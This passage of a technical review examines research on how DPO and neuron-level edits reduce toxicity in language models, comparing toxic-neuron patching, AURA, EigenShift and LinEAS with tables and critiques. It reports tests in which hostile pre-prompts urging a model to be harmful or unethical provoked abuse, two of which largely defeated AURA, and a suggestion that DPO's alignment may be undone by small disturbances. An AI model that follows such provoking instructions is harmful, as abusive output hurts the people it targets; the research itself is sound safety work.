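They also tried a stricter definition, which counts a neuron as toxic only if GPT-4o judged at least one of the ten tokens closest to its value vector to be toxic.

| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, base model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
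| Toxicity with the top 256 neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Neurons that promote toxic tokens | 59 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Toxicity with only these patched | 0.479 | 0.491 | 0.487 | 0.505 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Another table in the same paper gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise the 16.5% to about 18%. The smallest shares reflect changes in very few texts. With 1,199 prompts, the score changes by about 0.001 when one continuation goes from clearly toxic to harmless, so the three Gemma neurons changed roughly one text and the top 256 in Llama changed about ten.

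Llama's size may also lower its share, since the top 256 neurons are only 0.06% of its MLP neurons, compared with 0.26% in GPT-2 medium. But size can't be the whole reason, because Mistral has exactly as many MLP neurons as Llama and its share is five times as large.

In the earliest version of the paper, Yang and colleagues acknowledged that setting a neuron to values specific to each prompt would imitate DPO more closely than setting it to its average. But for a small set of toxic neurons, using the average probably overstates their share of DPO's effect. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on one token in twenty, just before an insult, and −0.1 on the others. Its average is 0.055. If DPO lowers the peaks to 2, the average becomes 0.005. Patching then holds the neuron at 0.005 on every token, which removes the peaks, whereas DPO only cut them by a third. The patched neurons should therefore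 promote insults less than they do in the tuned model, and the measured share is still small.

A more serious objection is that the test measures only the toxic neurons' effect on their own. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the model always writes its highest-scoring token. Suppose a swearword leads the best harmless word by 3 points, reducing the toxic neurons' activations cuts that lead by 1 point, and the rest of DPO's changes cut it by 2.5. Together they remove the swearword, but neither is enough alone, so each would get a share of 0%. Ruling this out would also require restoring the toxic neurons' old activations in the tuned model and measuring how much toxicity returns. The published experiments patch only the base model.

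Some of the fall in toxicity that the toxic neurons don't explain may also be a side effect of a general change in Llama's style during DPO. DPO raised Llama's log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69, so ordinary perplexity roughly doubled, from about 7 to 15. The training pairs may be responsible, because GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuations and DPO therefore taught Llama to prefer text from a much weaker model.

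### Ablation, and why the share was once 31.8% and then 4.9%

In the earliest version of the paper, Yang and colleagues switched off between 100 and 2,000 of the most toxic neurons, and this reduced toxicity less than DPO did. They zeroed only neurons with positive activations, because zeroing the negative ones can increase toxicity. If DPO worked by quietening the toxic neurons, switching them off completely should have worked at least as well. The test supports the patching result because it doesn't depend on averages from the tuned model and it suppresses the neurons more than DPO does. But it shares patching's other weakness, because it also changes only the toxic neurons.

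Yang, Sondej and colleagues' estimate changed greatly across several versions of their paper. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributed 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to dampened toxic neurons, while *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* attributed 4.9% to them. Both were 2024 workshop papers at the same conference.

Neither figure is a share of the fall in the toxicity score. They come from a calculation of how much less each neuron writes along the probe direction after DPO:

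Δᵢ = (mᵢ vᵢ − mᵢ′ vᵢ′) · ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe scaled to length 1, and the primes mark values after DPO. A positive Δᵢ means the neuron's output has moved away from toxicity. In the earliest version, Yang and colleagues summed the positive Δᵢ values and got 48.0. Neurons whose value vectors point towards toxicity and whose activations became less positive contributed 31.8% of this total, or about 15.3.

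The other neurons, however, moved towards toxicity and cancelled most of the gross fall of 48.0, leaving a net fall of 7.2. The toxic-aligned neurons therefore account for 31.8% of the gross fall and more than 200% of the net fall. Neither percentage measures how much abuse the model would write without those neurons.

The 4.9% probably reflects a narrower definition of a toxic neuron. The abstract contrasts toxic neurons with neurons "that do not promote toxic tokens", which suggests that a neuron had to promote recognisably toxic words to count as toxic. The 31.8% covers any active neuron that is even slightly aligned with the probe. If so, the drop from 31.8% to 4.9% results from the change in definition, not a new finding about DPO. The published version relies on patching instead, which at least measures a change in the generated text.

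### Sorting the neurons into four groups

Since the toxic neurons seem to supply so little of the effect, Yang and colleagues looked for the rest by calculating the same quantity, Δᵢ, for every MLP neuron. Between 52% and 58% of neurons, depending on the model, wrote less along the toxic direction after DPO, and the others wrote more. They grouped the neurons that wrote less by whether the value vector points towards the probe or away from it, and by whether the average activation before DPO was positive or negative.

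The following invented neurons show how each group can reduce toxicity. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by vᵢ · ŵ.

| Group | vᵢ · ŵ | Activation before and after DPO | Contribution before and after | Δᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive (TP) | 0.5 | 2 → 1.6 | 1.00 → 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Toxic-aligned, negative (TN) | 0.5 | −0.10 → −0.14 | −0.05 → −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Anti-toxic-aligned, positive (AP) | −0.5 | 1 → 1.2 | −0.50 → −0.60 | 0.10 |
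| Anti-toxic-aligned, negative (AN) | −0.5 | −0.10 → −0.06 | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.02 |

Lee and colleagues studied TP neurons. An AN neuron's value vector points away from toxicity, but its negative activation reverses that direction, so the neuron slightly promotes toxicity. DPO weakens this effect by moving the activation closer to zero. Most neurons in GPT-2 medium have negative activations, so AN and TN neurons together make up 90% of the model's 57,501 selected neurons. In the three larger models, each of the four groups makes up 20% to 30% of the selected neurons.

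Some anti-toxic value vectors have a recognisable meaning. Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of the vectors that point most directly away from the probe and looked up the nearest tokens. One reversed vector in GPT-2 medium is nearest to "maniac" and "thug", and another is nearest to "harmful", "worse" and "disturbing". When a neuron with one of the original vectors has a positive activation, it makes those words less likely.

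Most of the neurons in the four groups are not like this. In Llama, the groups hold 25.4%, 24.4%, 24.6% and 25.5% of the selected neurons, which is about what random assignment would produce. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, nearly every value vector has some small component along any given direction, and that component is positive about half the time. A probe for an unrelated topic, such as cooking terms, would therefore divide the neurons in much the same way.

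Yang and colleagues also observe that each group's activations move in the direction that its alignment calls for, with toxic-aligned neurons going down and anti-toxic ones going up. But that is nearly guaranteed. The value vectors hardly change during training, so

Δᵢ ≈ (mᵢ − mᵢ′)(vᵢ · ŵ)

and they selected the neurons for which this is positive. If vᵢ · ŵ is positive, the activation must have fallen. If it is negative, the activation must have risen. Across all neurons, including those that moved towards toxicity, the correlation between the change in activation and the neuron's alignment with the probe is between 0.001 and 0.004 in the four models. They describe the activation shifts as largely random.

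So the groups are best seen as a way to tally how neurons change. Yang and colleagues expect the same four to appear when DPO trains a model on other two-sided distinctions, such as biased versus unbiased text. They almost certainly will, because a model's neurons can be sorted into these groups for any direction and any change to the model. The small excess of neurons that move away from toxicity does need explaining, as does whether their changes are enough to produce DPO's effect on the text.

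### Patching the four groups

To answer the second of these questions, Yang and colleagues patched the groups into the base models, adding one group at a time.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| TP | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| TP and AN | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| TP, AN and TN | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
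| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO, for comparison | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups achieves 121% of DPO's reduction on GPT-2 medium and 117% on Mistral, but 85% on Llama and 94% on Gemma. The abstract's claim that the groups replicate DPO is fair if one allows a margin of about 20% either way.

The TP row is stronger evidence against the original toxic-neuron account than the result for the top 256. In Llama, the TP group contains every active neuron that leans towards toxicity and that DPO dampened, about 61,000 in total. Patching them all achieves 3% of DPO's effect. The exception is GPT-2 medium, at 41%, the model on which Lee and colleagues developed most of their explanation.

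The order of patching affects how much each group appears to contribute, though. In Llama, the four steps lower the score by 0.008, 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113, so each group appears to do more than the one before. This would be expected if the model keeps producing a swearword until enough small changes have accumulated to replace it. The TP group came first, so it may look less important than it is. In GPT-2 medium, by contrast, the largest reduction comes when AN is added to TP.

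Patching all four groups also doesn't quite imitate DPO, because it leaves out every neuron that moved towards toxicity. In the earliest version's figures, DPO produced a net fall of 7.2 along the probe, while the neurons that moved away from toxicity contributed a fall of 48.0. Patching only those neurons removes nearly all the opposing movement, which Yang and colleagues give as the likely reason why patching can outperform DPO. But with nearly seven times the movement along the toxic direction, it's surprising that patching doesn't easily outperform DPO everywhere. Either the probe measures only part of what lowers toxicity, or the neurons' individual contributions don't simply add up.

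As a check, they patched the neurons that had moved towards toxicity, and toxicity scores rose in all four models, to 0.853 in GPT-2 medium, 0.536 in Llama, 0.686 in Gemma and 0.611 in Mistral. This is good evidence that the sign of Δᵢ carries information about the text. The GPT-2 result is less informative because its log perplexity rose from 3.08 to 6.05 (from about 22 to over 400 in ordinary perplexity), so the model had largely stopped working.

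Patching the four groups kept log perplexity within 0.03 of the base model's in every model, which is closer than DPO kept it. However, patching lowered F1 from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2 medium and from 0.225 to 0.207 in Llama, while F1 after DPO was 0.195 and 0.221.

### Imitating DPO without training

Patching needs a tuned model to copy from. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that would produce similar changes using only the base model and a toxic direction. Their rule lowers the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raises those of neurons that point away from it:

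- if vᵢ · w is positive, mᵢ → mᵢ − α|mᵢ|
- if vᵢ · w is negative, mᵢ → mᵢ + α|mᵢ|

With α = 0.01, the activation of a toxic-aligned neuron falls from 2 to 1.98, or from −0.10 to −0.101. The activation of an anti-toxic neuron rises from 1 to 1.01, or from −0.10 to −0.099. The rule changes only a chosen fraction of the neurons in each group, and the main version takes those that rank highest by cosine similarity to the probe.

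The probe still requires a large set of labelled comments. To avoid needing these labels, they took the average embedding (the vector that represents a token inside the model) of five swearwords and subtracted the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". The difference replaces w in the rule.

The table gives toxicity scores, with F1 in brackets. All the edits use α = 0.01.

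| Method | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 (0.193) | 0.496 (0.225) | 0.488 (0.231) | 0.507 (0.221) |
| DPO | 0.210 (0.195) | 0.241 (0.221) | 0.245 (0.228) | 0.191 (0.223) |
| Probe, 55% of neurons | 0.203 (0.183) | 0.241 (0.196) | 0.216 (0.210) | 0.125 (0.202) |
| Probe, 80% of neurons | 0.123 (0.179) | 0.045 (0.186) | 0.199 (0.188) | 0.038 (0.179) |
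| No probe, 55% of neurons | 0.282 (0.180) | 0.318 (0.204) | 0.250 (0.198) | 0.239 (0.201) |
| No probe, 80% of neurons | 0.139 (0.176) | 0.116 (0.200) | 0.218 (0.180) | 0.057 (0.191) |

Yang and colleagues recommend editing 55% of the neurons as the best compromise. With the probe, this beats DPO on three models and ties with it on Llama. Without the probe, the same setting does worse than DPO on all four models, and matching DPO requires editing more neurons. At 80%, the probe-free version severely damages Llama's language modeling, raising its log perplexity from 1.94 to 5.82.

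The edit usually lowers F1. At the recommended setting with the probe, F1 falls by 5% in GPT-2 medium, 13% in Llama and 9% in the other two models. DPO changes it by less than 2% in every case. The paper calls the edit's effect a slight decrease, but F1 was low to begin with, and a 13% loss in word overlap could be noticeable. The edit does better than DPO on perplexity but worse on F1.

Ten words can nearly replace 561,808 labelled comments, which suggests that a model's score on the benchmark depends mostly on avoiding a small vocabulary. The subtraction experiments already indicated this.

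The edit's success is harder to interpret, because its effect seems to depend heavily on the fraction of neurons changed and hardly at all on the size of the change. When Yang and colleagues changed half of the neurons by 5%, toxicity fell less than when they changed 55% of them by only 1%. In Mistral, the toxicity scores were 0.264 and 0.125, respectively. If toxicity falls because many tiny changes add up along the toxic direction, larger changes should reduce it more.

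This is stranger when they choose the neurons with the smallest activations instead of ranking neurons by alignment with the probe. Changing an activation that is already close to zero by 1% should have almost no effect, but in GPT-2 medium it cut toxicity from 0.545 to 0.111, a larger reduction than the main version of the edit achieved.

One possible explanation is that the edit does more than shift the neurons' activations slightly. The paper defines the activations in these formulas as averages over prompts and tokens. If the edit sets each selected neuron to its slightly adjusted average, it stops more than half of the MLP neurons from responding to the text. Neurons with a small average but occasional large peaks would lose those peaks, and the fraction of neurons edited would matter far more than α, as it does in the results. The paper doesn't report a control with α = 0, which would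 hold the neurons at their averages without moving them away from toxicity.

This explanation also has a problem, because freezing more than half of a language model's neurons should damage it badly, yet log perplexity in GPT-2 medium stays at 3.08. The same puzzle applies to patching the four groups, which, read literally, fixes 58% of that model's MLP neurons at constant values. Someone could settle the matter fairly quickly with the code that Yang and colleagues have released. Until then, the edit is weak evidence that DPO works by accumulating small shifts along a toxic direction.

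### One direction or several

The whole analysis also depends on a single probe for each model. A different probe direction would change the four groups, the value of Δᵢ and the editing rule. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), DPO training guided by a text classifier cut a model's toxicity rate from 0.23 to 0.11, while training guided by one or ten probes cut it to 0.14 to 0.15. Probes therefore capture much, but not all, of what makes text toxic. The comparison may overstate the text classifier's advantage if the final grader resembles it.

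Yang and colleagues tried to replace the probe in GPT-2 medium with their three-axis toxic subspace, but they decided that they couldn't assign neurons to coherent groups and went back to the single probe. Besides the 74.7% of value vectors with mixed signs across the axes, they found that 74.3% of neurons became less toxic on at least one axis after DPO and more toxic on at least one other.

Both percentages are almost exactly what chance would produce, since three random signs fail to all match 75% of the time (1 − 2/8). So although the paper presents the disagreement as a complication, the simpler explanation seems to be that a typical neuron's sign on each axis is close to random, as is the direction in which DPO moves it. The single probe avoids this problem only because it has no other axis to disagree with. A small minority of neurons may still be consistently toxic on all three axes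 and would be worth studying, but dividing the entire network by sign hides them among tens of thousands of others.

### How much of the bypass account survives

Lee and colleagues' observation that toxic neurons fire less after DPO still holds, as does their finding that the weights barely change, which Yang and colleagues reproduced in all four models. Toxic neurons remain the largest individual contributors in most cases. When Yang and colleagues ranked neurons by Δᵢ, the TP group dominated the top ranks in GPT-2 medium, Gemma and Mistral, and the AN group became important further down. In Llama, the groups were evenly mixed throughout the ranking. In the earliest version of their paper, Yang and colleagues found that TP neurons led among the top 200 but that the four groups contributed more evenly around rank 3,000.

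DPO does not reduce toxicity mainly by quietening these neurons. Even in GPT-2 medium, patching the top 256 gives less than a quarter of DPO's effect.

The offset δ that Lee and colleagues proposed fits the evidence better. Every neuron in the later layers takes the shifted stream as input, so δ changes the input of neuron i by kᵢ · δ, regardless of what that neuron writes. If a neuron's key has little to do with whether its value vector leans towards the probe, the resulting changes in activation will look random relative to that lean, as Yang and colleagues found. Their distributed shifts are compatible with an offset and may even result from it.

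An offset can also lower toxicity without passing through any neuron. Whatever DPO adds to the residual stream in layer 10 remains after the last layer unless later layers cancel it, and the vocabulary matrix turns it directly into a higher or lower score for each word. Patching toxic neurons in the base model doesn't reproduce this direct effect, changes in the attention heads, or the small changes to the value vectors that Lee and colleagues thought were the source of the offset.

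If a few toxic neurons carried most of DPO's effect, a developer could make alignment harder to undo by protecting or deleting them. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that DPO thinly masks the model's toxic abilities, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might undo the masking. This is plausible because DPO's changes are small and widespread, but they didn't test it by disturbing a tuned model.

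## Can toxic neurons be found by how well they detect toxic text?

Lee and colleagues identified toxic neurons by their output, ranking them by how closely their value vectors match a probe. Neurons can instead be chosen by what they respond to. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) measured how well each neuron's response separates toxic sentences from harmless ones, then turned down the neurons that did this best. This cut toxicity scores by 24% to 54% across seven models without retraining. But a neuron that detects toxic text doesn't necessarily help produce it, and the experiments only partly settle whether these neurons do.

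### Scoring each neuron as a detector

Suau and colleagues ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments through each model. For every neuron, they recorded the highest response to any token in a comment, measured before the nonlinear function σ. They treated this peak as the neuron's toxicity rating for the whole comment and graded the ratings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher rating than a random non-toxic one:

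AUROC = P( z_toxic > z_non-toxic )

Suppose a neuron peaks at 5 and 2 on two toxic comments, and at 3, 1 and 0 on three harmless ones. The toxic comment has the higher peak in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, whatever the proportion of toxic comments in the data.

Suau and colleagues call any neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 an expert, which is a loose definition. With 500 comments in one class and 2,000 in the other, the AUROC of a neuron unrelated to toxicity has a standard error of about 0.014, so many such neurons will score 0.51 or 0.52 by chance.

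They also use "neuron" broadly, to mean any output of a linear layer in an MLP. This includes each coordinate of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. In gated models, the two factors of each activation count as separate neurons. By this definition, Mistral-7B has just over a million neurons.

AUROC favours broad detectors over specific ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on one slur, which appears in 10% of the toxic comments and none of the harmless ones. It ranks those toxic comments above every harmless one but gives the other 90% the same score as the harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A neuron that loosely tracks an angry tone could score higher, even if the slur neuron does far more to make the model write the slur.

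### Zeroing, damping and AURA

In earlier work, Suau and two colleagues had made models write about a chosen concept by holding its expert neurons at a high value. They reported that setting the same neurons to zero did not remove the concept, but gave no measurements. *Whispering Experts* supplies them for toxicity and compares three interventions. The first zeroes the k neurons with the highest AUROC. The second multiplies all k by the same constant. The third, AURA (for AUROC adaptation), gives every neuron above 0.5 its own multiplier:

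z → 2(1 − AUROC) z

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its response, and one with 0.9 keeps 20%. A neuron with 0.51 keeps 98%, so defining experts this broadly does little harm here. The strongest damping in any of the models leaves 20% to 30% of the response, so the best detectors have an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9.

AURA needs no tuning, whereas zeroing requires choosing k, and constant damping requires choosing both k and the constant. A developer can make AURA's change permanent by multiplying the neuron's row of weights and its bias by the same number. The edited model runs as fast as the original.

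Because the multiplier applies before σ, the neuron's output doesn't shrink in proportion. In GPT-2 XL, where σ is GELU, AURA cuts an input of 2 to 0.4 for a neuron with an AUROC of 0.9. The activation falls from 1.95 to 0.26, 13% of the original. An input of −3 becomes −0.6, and the activation goes from −0.004 to −0.16. So AURA reduces the neuron's activation when it is active but makes its slight negative activation much larger when it is inactive. If the value vector promotes insults, the neuron now makes them slightly less likely on ordinary text, which may be part of why the method works.

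Suau and colleagues compared the interventions most fully on MPT-7B. They measured toxicity as the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over 5,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They graded the continuations with an open classifier that agrees fairly well with Perspective (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

| Intervention on MPT-7B | Fall in toxicity | Change in perplexity |
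|---|---|---|
| Zero the best number of neurons | 1.1-fold | +0.06 |
| Zero every neuron above 0.5 | model collapses | above 1,000 |
| Damp the best number by the best constant | 2.3-fold | +0.92 |
| Damp every neuron above 0.5 by the best constant | model collapses | above 1,000 |
| AURA | 1.8-fold | +0.34 |

Zeroing a small number of neurons helps slightly, but zeroing more than about 2,000 raises both perplexity and toxicity. Halving their responses instead works for up to about 4,000 neurons. This suggests that many of these neurons also perform other necessary functions. AURA can modify far more neurons because it barely changes the ones that are weak detectors.

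In the most important control, Suau and colleagues damped randomly chosen sets of neurons in five separate runs. This raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, so merely disturbing the model is not enough to reduce toxicity.

### Results on seven models

The next table gives toxicity scores, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets. For zeroing, Suau and colleagues chose the number of neurons that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 2.

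| Model | No intervention | Zeroing, best k | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 (29.07) | 0.348 (28.90) | 0.289 (28.11) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 (9.00) | 0.346 (8.99) | 0.180 (9.52) |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 (7.39) | 0.389 (7.38) | 0.243 (7.63) |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 (5.98) | 0.290 (6.04) | 0.187 (6.32) |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 (5.72) | 0.341 (5.78) | 0.240 (5.98) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 (5.98) | 0.131 (7.92) | 0.218 (7.96) |
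| Mistral-7B | 0.380 (6.24) | 0.103 (6.78) | 0.173 (6.96) |

AURA is clearly better than plain zeroing on the first five models, but on Llama-2 and Mistral, zeroing gives lower toxicity and slightly lower perplexity. The best damping constant for Mistral was zero, so this result gives no reason to leave neurons partly active in that model.

Zeroing lowered Llama-2's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 49.0% to 31.8%, while AURA lowered it to 46.4%. The difference was smaller on Mistral, where accuracy fell from 59.3% to 52.8% with zeroing and to 56.7% with AURA.

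Suau and colleagues point out that these two models have gated neurons and the others don't, but they don't settle on an explanation. Mistral also has stronger top detectors than MPT-7B or Falcon-7B and fewer experts overall, which may be another factor. If a model concentrates its response to toxicity in fewer units, switching them off should do less damage to its other abilities.

AURA works much better on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones. In Falcon-7B, it reduced the probability of producing toxic text at least once in 25 attempts from 0.286 to 0.087 for non-toxic prompts, and from 0.737 to 0.522 for toxic prompts.

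Perplexity also understates the damage. Falcon-7B's TriviaQA score dropped from 38.2% to 22.7%, partly because the edited model tends to answer in full sentences and the test accepts only exact matches. Accepting any answer that contained the original model's answer reduced the loss from 15.5 points to about 9. Much of the damage doesn't show in the average over five reasoning tests because the score on one of them, TruthfulQA, went up.

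Human judges compared continuations with and without AURA for 100 prompts per model. On average, they judged AURA's version less toxic in 35% of comparisons and the original less toxic in 14%. But they also found AURA's version less coherent in 32% of comparisons and more coherent in only 14%. For Llama-2, the coherence figures were 50% and 7%.

### Helpful and hostile instructions

Suau and colleagues also tested Falcon-7B-instruct, a version of Falcon-7B tuned to follow instructions. They put different pre-prompts (instructions placed before the text to continue) in front of the benchmark prompts. Eleven asked for kind or harmless text, and twelve tried to provoke abuse. Averaging the scores they report for each group gives the following:

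| Pre-prompt | Without AURA | With AURA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.175 |
| Helpful (average of 11) | 0.309 | 0.166 |
| Hostile (average of 12) | 0.654 | 0.349 |

Without a pre-prompt, AURA achieves almost the same reduction as on the base Falcon-7B. Helpful pre-prompts add very little to AURA, raising the reduction from 2.20-fold to 2.35-fold. Suau and colleagues emphasise the larger gain over using those pre-prompts without AURA, which gives a 1.28-fold reduction. AURA did worse with three of the eleven pre-prompts than with none. The best pre-prompt was a request to write like a peaceful, ethical and wise person such as Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi, which brought the score down to 0.131.

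The results with hostile instructions are more impressive. An instruction not to say "anything nice" raised toxicity to 0.684, and AURA cut it to 0.272, which is lower than the original model's toxicity with no instruction. AURA more than offset the hostile instruction in ten of the twelve cases.

It failed on the other two prompts. With a request to imitate a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", toxicity fell only from 0.767 to 0.697. With a long instruction to be as harmful as possible, which also asked for foolish text, toxicity was still 0.612. Suau and colleagues think the search missed the relevant neurons because the Jigsaw comments may not cover ideas such as "unethical" and "foolish".

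That can't be the whole explanation, because the grader, also trained on Jigsaw comments, still flagged at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for most prompts. The model could evidently write the familiar kind of abuse even with the neurons that best detect toxicity damped. It may have used neurons that AURA hardly damps, or the instruction may have been strong enough to overcome the damping.

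### Does a neuron that detects toxicity also cause it?

A neuron can respond strongly to insults without helping the model write them. For example, a neuron that fires on abusive text might have an AUROC of 0.9 and a value vector that promotes "sorry" and "please". AURA would remove most of its response and probably make the model ruder. A neuron could also contribute to toxicity indirectly, by detecting a hostile tone in an early layer and activating later neurons that promote insults. Damping it would then reduce toxicity even though its own value vector promotes nothing offensive.

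The random-neuron control shows that the detectors affect toxicity as a group, but not that they do so because they represent toxicity. Toxic comments may also be angrier, more casual or more often addressed to "you" than harmless ones. Damping neurons that detect casual writing could make a model write more formally, and so make it less likely to produce insults.

Some results suggest this. GPT-2 XL became better at predicting Wikipedia after the intervention, with perplexity falling from 29.07 to 28.11. Falcon-7B began answering trivia questions in full sentences. When asked to continue "Giraffes are" without being nice, the original Falcon-7B-instruct called giraffes stupid and ugly, while the edited model described them as large, hoofed mammals.

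Suau and colleagues report, as evidence that AURA targets toxicity, that it raised perplexity on toxic Jigsaw comments by a median of 193 and on Wikipedia articles by at most 2. But the articles also differ from the comments in style. Harmless comments from the same website would make a fairer comparison. Another fairer comparison would be to damp neurons that distinguish casual from formal writing when neither is abusive.

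Matched examples reduce this problem. In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) applied AURA's formula to models that take both images and text, with a stricter AUROC threshold for choosing neurons. They selected the neurons using 2,163 pairs, each containing a toxic answer about an image and a detoxified version of it, so both answers share a topic. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 45.0% to 4.5%. This measure covers fraud, malware and other illegal activity as well as abuse, so these neurons may have more to do with harmful requests in general than with toxic language.

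### The case against expert neurons

In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) argue that single neurons are too unreliable to guide an intervention. In Llama-3.1, 18.6% of neurons had an AUROC above 0.5, and only 7.1% were above 0.55. They then sorted each layer's complete internal states into two clusters, without using the toxicity labels, and checked how well the clusters matched the labels. On English comments, layers averaged an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.55 for neurons. On Chinese posts, the figures were 0.61 and 0.57.

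This is a weak argument against AURA. The neuron figure seems to describe a typical expert, but AURA acts mainly on the best experts, which score 0.85 to 0.9 in Suau and colleagues' data, much higher than a layer's 0.63. Clustering also extracts little of the information in a layer, since Lee and colleagues' probe classified comments with 94% accuracy from the last layer alone.

More than three-quarters of the neurons score below 0.5. Shaik and colleagues interpret these low scores as the behaviour of random classifiers, but about half of random classifiers would score above 0.5. One possible cause is comment length. A longer text gives a neuron more chances to reach a high peak, so an uninformative neuron will score below 0.5 if the harmless comments are longer on average. The cut-off between expert and non-expert would then depend partly on text length.

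Their second argument is stronger. They distinguish neurons that detect toxicity from components that generate it, and object that AURA suppresses both. A model might need its detectors to recognise abuse and respond sensibly. Their alternative, EigenShift, leaves every neuron alone and edits only the vocabulary matrix E. Singular value decomposition splits that matrix into separate directions:

E = U Σ Vᵀ, so the score of token w is Σᵢ sᵢ u_wi (vᵢ · h)

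Here h is the model's final internal state, vᵢ is a direction in it, sᵢ is that direction's strength, and u_wi is its effect on token w. Shaik and colleagues use a classifier to mark the toxic tokens in text the model wrote, then take the internal states from which the model chose those tokens. For each direction, they compute how much higher vᵢ · h is on average in those states than in non-toxic ones. They then shrink sᵢ for the directions with the largest differences. Like AUROC, this difference is a correlation, but with the model writing toxic words rather than reading them.

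Shaik and colleagues compared EigenShift with their own runs of the earlier methods. The table gives the percentage of toxic output, with perplexity in brackets.

| Model | No intervention | AURA | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11.13 (6.23) | 3.59 (19.30) | 4.71 (9.84) |
| Mistral-7B | 9.89 (6.26) | 6.75 (8.26) | 4.65 (9.89) |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.80 (22.14) | 8.10 (20.64) | 8.01 (21.97) |
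| MPT-7B | 11.13 (6.80) | 2.83 (7.66) | 2.33 (6.90) |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74 (8.99) | 2.91 (10.29) | 3.24 (9.33) |

MPT-7B is the only model on which EigenShift both reduces toxicity more than AURA and does less damage. The paper ranks AURA first on that model because it reports a 99.75% reduction in toxicity, but the rates in its table give 75%. On Llama-2 and Falcon, EigenShift allows a little more toxicity than AURA but does less damage. On Mistral, it allows less toxicity but does more damage. Neither method reduces toxicity much in GPT-2 XL.

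The perplexity of 19.30 that Shaik and colleagues report for AURA on Llama-2 is also far from the 7.96 that Suau and colleagues measured. The two teams' results for the unedited model are close, so their versions of AURA probably differ. Shaik and colleagues report that zeroing raises Llama-2's perplexity above 43,000, which resembles the collapse Suau and colleagues saw when they zeroed every neuron that scored above 0.5 in MPT-7B. When Suau and colleagues tuned the number of neurons they zeroed, zeroing was their most effective method on Llama-2.

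EigenShift's result on Llama-2 may be overstated. Shaik and colleagues reached 4.71% toxicity by removing 1,024 of the 4,096 directions. In their tests with other settings, toxicity was 9.28% after weakening just five directions by a tenth, and 9.42% after removing those five. Edits this small should change almost nothing, which suggests that the unedited model's true rate in these tests was nearer 9.4% than 11.13%. The reduction would then be about 50% instead of 58%.

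The selection rule, as the paper states it, also has a mathematical problem because singular value decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction. Reversing both vᵢ and its effects on the tokens leaves the matrix unchanged but turns a large positive difference between toxic and non-toxic states into a large negative one. A rule that picks the largest positive differences could therefore miss a strongly toxic direction if the software returns it reversed. Ranking the differences by absolute size would avoid this.

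To show EigenShift at its best, Shaik and colleagues use a news-style sentence in which the edit changes an allegation of rape to one of assault. The original sentence was not abusive, and the new one is less precise. Editing the output matrix may preserve a model's ability to recognise abuse internally while making it harder for the model to write about abuse accurately.

### How few activations need to change?

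Three of the researchers behind AURA later worked on a method that learns which activations to change. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, call it LinEAS, for linear end-to-end activation steering. It gives each activation a multiplier and a shift:

z → ωz + b

AURA has the same form, with ω = 2(1 − AUROC) and b = 0, but it sets each multiplier separately. A change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer, so multipliers chosen separately may work badly together. LinEAS therefore learns all the multipliers and shifts jointly, using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. It adjusts them until each activation has a similar distribution of values on both sets.

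On Qwen-7B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 3.92% to 1.88% on *RealToxicityPrompts*, and from 25.16% to 15.39% on a harder set of prompts. Perplexity rose from 10.67 to 10.83, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 74.26% to 73.56%. The largest improvement was on Gemma-2-2B, where the toxic share fell from 4.00% to 0.73% on *RealToxicityPrompts*.

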